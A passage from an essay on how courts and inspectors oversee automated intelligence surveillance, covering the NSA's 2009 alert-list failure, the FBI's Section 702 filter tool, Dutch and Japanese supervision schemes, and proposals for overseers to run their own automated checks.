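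Secrecy makes it difficult to trace reports to their origin. Two agencies may use different code names for the same informant, so neither can see that their reports share a source. A small, separate office could give each source a random number and attach it to every report from that source. Readers would then know that three reports came from one informant without learning who it was. But the office would hold a list of the service's most valuable sources, which a foreign spy would want even more than the register of decoys.

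## Courts and inspectors overseeing automated surveillance

Intelligence agencies also answer to outsiders, such as judges and inspectors who decide whether surveillance is lawful. These overseers may see secret files, but they usually rely on the agency to explain how its software works. For more than two and a half years, a US court let the NSA collect telephone records based on an incorrect explanation.

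### The NSA's alert list

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers US government requests for intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret. In May 2006 it allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk. These records list which numbers were in contact and when, but not what was said. Because nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating, the court allowed the NSA to search the archive for a number only if it had "reasonable, articulable suspicion", based on facts it could state, that the number was connected with particular terrorist groups.

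Each day, before incoming records reached the archive, software compared them with an alert list of telephone identifiers, such as phone numbers, that interested counterterrorism analysts. A match produced an alert. If the identifier had met the court's standard, software could then trace its contacts through the archive. Otherwise, the alert was a sign to analysts that the identifier might be worth assessing.

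The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list (11%) had met the standard as of 15 January 2009.

The NSA's lawyers had accepted this design in 2006 because they thought the condition applied only to "archived" data. The judge wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so under its reading it could have avoided the condition whenever it liked.

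The court had not objected sooner because the NSA had given it a false description of the list. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report on the programme and asked colleagues to check its accuracy. The draft stated that every foreign number on the list had met the standard. Nobody corrected it, and the NSA repeated the claim in later reports. The totals were also wrong. In December 2008 the NSA reported that the alert list held 27,090 identifiers, but that was the number of approved entries in a separate table of past decisions.

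An inspector who audited that table would have been checking the wrong list. Two identifiers drawn at random from the real one would have been enough to expose the problem, since

chance of finding at least one unapproved identifier = 1 − (1,935 ÷ 17,835)² ≈ 99%.

The error came out through conversation, without a sophisticated audit. At a briefing on 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers who knew the court's rule discussed the alert list with NSA staff who knew the software. The lawyers emailed the same day to check their understanding. The NSA confirmed most of it on 14 January, and the department told the court the next day.

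The NSA first tried to repair the process while it was running. Staff mistakenly loaded the approved entries from the table of past decisions as the new alert list. About 600 US numbers on that list had never had the required legal review. The NSA shut the process down on 24 January.

### The court's remedies

The NSA admitted there had been "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. The judge concluded that the safeguards had never worked effectively and that the court no longer had confidence in the government's compliance. On the four tests of a review, the court had time and power, but nearly all its evidence came from the agency it was reviewing.

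The court let collection continue but barred analysts from accessing the data. The government needed the court's approval for each search unless there was an imminent threat to life. In those emergencies, it had to report the search by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before regaining regular access, the NSA had to review the whole system and swear that its technical remedies had passed tests.

The review, which the NSA (2009) published in declassified form, compared 248 parts of the system with 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. One was a database that the agency's auditors had not known about. Another was that about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been given access to search results. The NSA had removed their link in the summer of 2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in. The agency acknowledged that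 its oversight had focused mainly on what analysts did, so the automated steps received less scrutiny.

Despite training and warnings, 31 analysts searched the records without realising it over five days in April 2008, using 2,373 unapproved identifiers. The NSA then changed its search tool so that analysts had to acknowledge what they were accessing, but one analyst had not installed the new version. In February 2009 the agency added a software lock that rejected unapproved identifiers. The Justice Department also promised that its lawyers and the NSA's would approve every new automated query process before it ran.

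In September 2009 the court restored the NSA's power to approve identifiers, as Bauman (2009), an NSA official, told Congress. That same month, the NSA reported several more instances of mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid, 2014). Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015.

### A filter or a search?

A similar problem has since arisen at the FBI. Section 702 of US surveillance law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. FBI staff must follow special rules when they search this material for information about an American. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that an FBI "filtering" tool allowed such searches without the required counting, approvals or audits. The FBI switched it off in early 2025.

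The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool more mildly, as a dropdown menu for narrowing a query. It cites a report by the US privacy oversight board that found 98.5% compliance with the latest rules and a fall in searches for Americans from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The Brennan Center replies that the 2024 figures left out searches made with the tool. This objection is sound for 2024 but weaker for 2025, when the tool was off for most of the year.

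The dispute may not be over. The American Prospect (2026) reports that a newer ruling, still classified in May, requires agencies to redesign their filter tools to comply with the rules on Americans' information. As with the alert list, someone had designed a step that worked like a search but did not count as one, so an overseer who receives only a count of searches will not discover it.

### Binding supervision in the Netherlands

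The Netherlands has moved some of its checks from before an operation to during it. Normally a minister authorises the use of a power such as hacking, and an independent commission, the TIB, then makes a binding decision on whether the authorisation is lawful before the operation begins. Since July 2024, a temporary law has applied to operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, mainly Russia and China. It lets the civilian and military intelligence services add a target's new server or telephone to an operation without a fresh request. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises the operation and can order the services to stop the operation and destroy the data.

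The purpose is speed, because a hacker can change servers in minutes. The *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025), a letter to parliament from the interior and defence ministers, criticises the TIB for taking more than four weeks to decide a few requests.

Unlike prior approval, supervision during an operation does not make the services wait when the overseer is absent. This mattered immediately because the CTIVD lacked staff and office space. CTIVD (2025) states that full binding supervision began only on 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the law took effect, although the government had promised ten extra posts in 2022. The TIB refused to assess requests that the CTIVD could not supervise, so the services used several of the new powers little or not at all. This precaution was sensible, but it depended on a second overseer's willingness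 to refuse.

Supervision during an operation also comes too late to prevent some harms. The CTIVD can have data destroyed, but it cannot make an analyst forget the data or retrieve a copy from another country. When the services want to give a foreign partner data from exploratory bulk interception, they must notify the CTIVD and wait five days. The CTIVD can give only an advisory opinion, and it wants the power to give a binding one.

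There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. By December 2025 the CTIVD had issued no binding rulings of unlawfulness. It says milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could go further. That is plausible, but the CTIVD had held its full powers for only two months. The ministers report, based on interviews inside the services, that the law made the services faster and more flexible, but they concede that they cannot yet tell whether it has met its aims. In the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, members of the GroenLinks-PvdA party also judged the evaluation incomplete.

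The Dutch intelligence services have not used their power under the law to run automated analysis on bulk interception data, because they and their overseers disagree about its legal scope. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the supervisor CTIVD announced an inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated analysis. The temporary law expires in 2028. According to a Tweede Kamer debate, the government has opened a consultation on a bill that would merge the TIB and the CTIVD.

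### Filters as a privacy safeguard

Japan relies on software to keep officials away from private messages. A May 2025 law lets the government collect internet traffic to detect cyberattacks and lets the police and armed forces disable the servers behind them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, written before the law passed, describes automatic filtering that extracts only material related to attacks. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* adds that the government will identify threats from internet addresses and traffic patterns rather than message content.

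Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025) explains that the law lets the government collect traffic merely passing through Japan only when it would be difficult to detect an attack in other ways. The government may collect traffic within Japan only if the infrastructure operator involved consents. An independent commission must approve or review the government's actions.

*Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Japan's cabinet decided in March 2026 to begin operations on 1 October. It also reports concern that the monitoring could violate the constitution's protection of the secrecy of communications. Even if operations began on schedule, two months of operation is too little to judge the filter or the commission.

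A filter's effect on privacy depends heavily on its error rate. Suppose a filter examines ten billion records a day, of which 10,000 relate to attacks. If it keeps 99% of those and wrongly keeps one in a thousand of the rest, officials will receive 9,900 relevant records and about ten million irrelevant ones. A filter that keeps only traffic with known hostile servers would wrongly keep far fewer records, but it would miss an attacker who used a new server. The commission would need the real figures to judge whether the safeguard works.

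Adversaries can also hide in the traffic that a filter discards. After a referendum on surveillance, the Dutch government promised to discard traffic from streaming and download services, such as Netflix, Spotify and BitTorrent, before the intelligence services could examine it. Ministers now say that hostile actors use such services. A temporary law dropped the promise for cyber operations, but the intelligence services could not maintain one collection system with the filter and another without it. The ministers therefore proposed to drop the promise for all operations and delete irrelevant data later.

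That would protect privacy less, because the data would stay inside the agency for longer. Tweede Kamer's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD* (2026) records a motion of 9 June asking the government to extend "positive filtering" to other investigations, with no objection from either overseer. Positive filtering presumably keeps traffic that meets chosen criteria instead of discarding traffic from named companies. It would give an adversary no published list of places to hide, but the choice of criteria would become the most important thing to review.

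### Does a search intrude if nobody reads the results?

The case that Japan's filter protects privacy is strongest if software can search messages without intruding on anyone. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in 2005 that it can, because a computer is not sentient. He added that machine sifting protects most people's privacy by keeping their data from human readers.

Marion Oswald, who co-wrote a study of British public attitudes, told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and no one sees the data. The US court's 2009 order also treated the alert list's comparisons as access to the records, whether or not an analyst saw a match. But the judge was only interpreting an earlier order of the court, so the ruling does not settle whether automated analysis is intrusive when no one sees the data.

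In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that bulk interception affects privacy from the moment of collection and that the intrusion grows as software applies search terms, analysts read the results, and the agency keeps or shares them. The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the interception at the start, the state must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate, and there must be supervision and an independent review afterwards.

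This graduated view fits the cases better than either extreme. If software checks a million people's records and finds no match, each person loses much less privacy than someone whose file an analyst reads. They still lose some, because the agency holds their records and may later misuse or lose them. The NSA also had a tool that returned only how many contacts a phone number had and when, without naming them. An analyst using it could learn that a number was active and worth pursuing while reading almost nothing.

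Posner's argument weakens as more of the pipeline is automated. In 2005 a match mattered mainly because a person would look at it. If the next step is another program that blocks an account or breaks into a computer, as in the NSA's implant systems, someone can be harmed without any official reading anything, and a rule that protects people only from human readers would not protect them.

### Britain and the secrecy problem

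In its 2021 judgment, the court found that Britain's earlier law lacked independent authorisation and adequate control over search terms. The complaints dated from 2013, and Britain had replaced the law by the time the court ruled. Both a minister and a judicial commissioner must now approve a bulk interception warrant. The judgment remains the main European standard in 2026, but the court examines laws and complaints and does not routinely test whether an agency's software complies with the law.

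Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, tried to establish how British agencies use AI. The campaign group had to piece together leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It concluded that agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, and that they do so with "few guardrails". The conclusion about capabilities is an informed inference, but the one about guardrails is harder to support because outsiders would see little trace of secret internal rules. The group does point out that new laws often exempt the agencies.

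The agencies present their use of AI as a benefit. In a 2024 article quoted by Privacy International, the heads of the CIA and MI6 described using it to summarise material, find important information and test the secrecy of their own operations. Britain's main overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), describes its scrutiny as "rigorous" and "independent" in *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*. IPCO's confidence and Privacy International's alarm are compatible, since an agency can be exempt from general rules on AI and still need warrants and face inspections. But the public cannot check IPCO's claims any more easily than Privacy International's.

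Overseers can publish more without naming targets. In June 2026, New Zealand's inspector-general released *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), a public summary of a review of the country's two intelligence agencies. An earlier part of the review covered how such agencies might use AI and why it is hard to oversee.

IPCO has also been willing to criticise an agency. *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* describes "serious and systemic failures" at MI5. An official speaking to a BBC journalist had departed from the policy of neither confirming nor denying an agent's status. Some people at MI5 knew this, but courts received a false account, and evidence in MI5's own file should have prompted further enquiries. No software was involved, but judges had again relied on an agency's description that its own records suggested was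 wrong.

### Overseers' own automated checks

One remedy is to let overseers run their own software inside an agency's systems. A program could compare all 17,835 identifiers on the alert list with the approved ones in seconds, while a person spending a minute on each would need nearly 300 hours. If overseers had run such a program on the first day, it would have exposed the mismatch even if nobody understood the whole system.

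The CTIVD already has direct access to the Dutch services' systems, where its staff look up policies, recorded communications and other documents. It can also question employees under oath and hire experts. Automated checks would cover every recorded action, not only the documents that inspectors choose to look up.

A program that can read everything an agency does would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The safest arrangement is probably to run it on the agency's premises and let it send out only counts and suspected violations. But the agency would then control the computer and could give the program incomplete records, deliberately or by accident. Overseers can reduce this risk by keeping digital fingerprints of the logs, which would reveal later changes but not events that were never logged. The program should read the database's own record of access as well as each search tool's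 logs, because logs from known tools would not have included searches through the FBI's filter.

Overseers might also trust a check that has stopped working. In a separate matter cited in the 2009 order, an NSA filter against excessive collection had not worked since a site opened in July 2008, but the agency established this only in January 2009. Overseers could test for such failures by planting a harmless record that breaks the rules and seeing whether the program reports it.

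Software cannot decide whether a suspicion is reasonable. The NSA marked about 3,000 US identifiers as approved without the required legal review, and software that relied on that mark would have passed them all. Automated checks therefore work best for rules with a definite answer, such as whether an approval exists, while inspectors examine a sample of the approvals. Using both would give overseers evidence that does not depend on an agency's description. That evidence is worth the added security risk for programmes that search millions of people's records.

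### Which overseers can examine deception

Most of these bodies exist to supervise how agencies obtain information, not how they mislead an opponent. The last column below is partly inferred from their mandates, because none has published a review of an automated deception operation.

| Body | What it reviews | Can it examine deception? |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Surveillance requests and compliance with its orders | No, it sees collection and the use of what agencies collect |
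| Dutch TIB | Ministers' authorisation of certain powers | Only if the operation needs one of those powers |
| Dutch CTIVD | Whether the two services' conduct is lawful | Yes |
| British IPCO | Use of covert investigatory powers | Yes, if the operation uses such a power, for example by running an informant |
| Japan's commission | Collection of traffic data and action against servers | Nothing in the published descriptions suggests so |
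| European Court of Human Rights | Complaints that a state violated somebody's rights | In principle, but the victim has to know enough to complain |

In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees and the agencies' inspectors general oversee deception instead. In any country, a government may be able to put a false file on its own server without a warrant or covert power, so the CTIVD may be the only body in the table that could review it. The CTIVD judges only whether an operation is lawful, not whether it is wise or effective.

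This division can also weaken the oversight of collection. A counterintelligence service might plant a false document containing a real telephone number, and a second agency might steal a copy from a foreign server. The document could then give the second agency seemingly reasonable grounds to suspect the number's owner. A court that sees only the surveillance request would have no reason to doubt those grounds. Before approving the request, judges could require the agency to check its evidence against its country's register of decoys.
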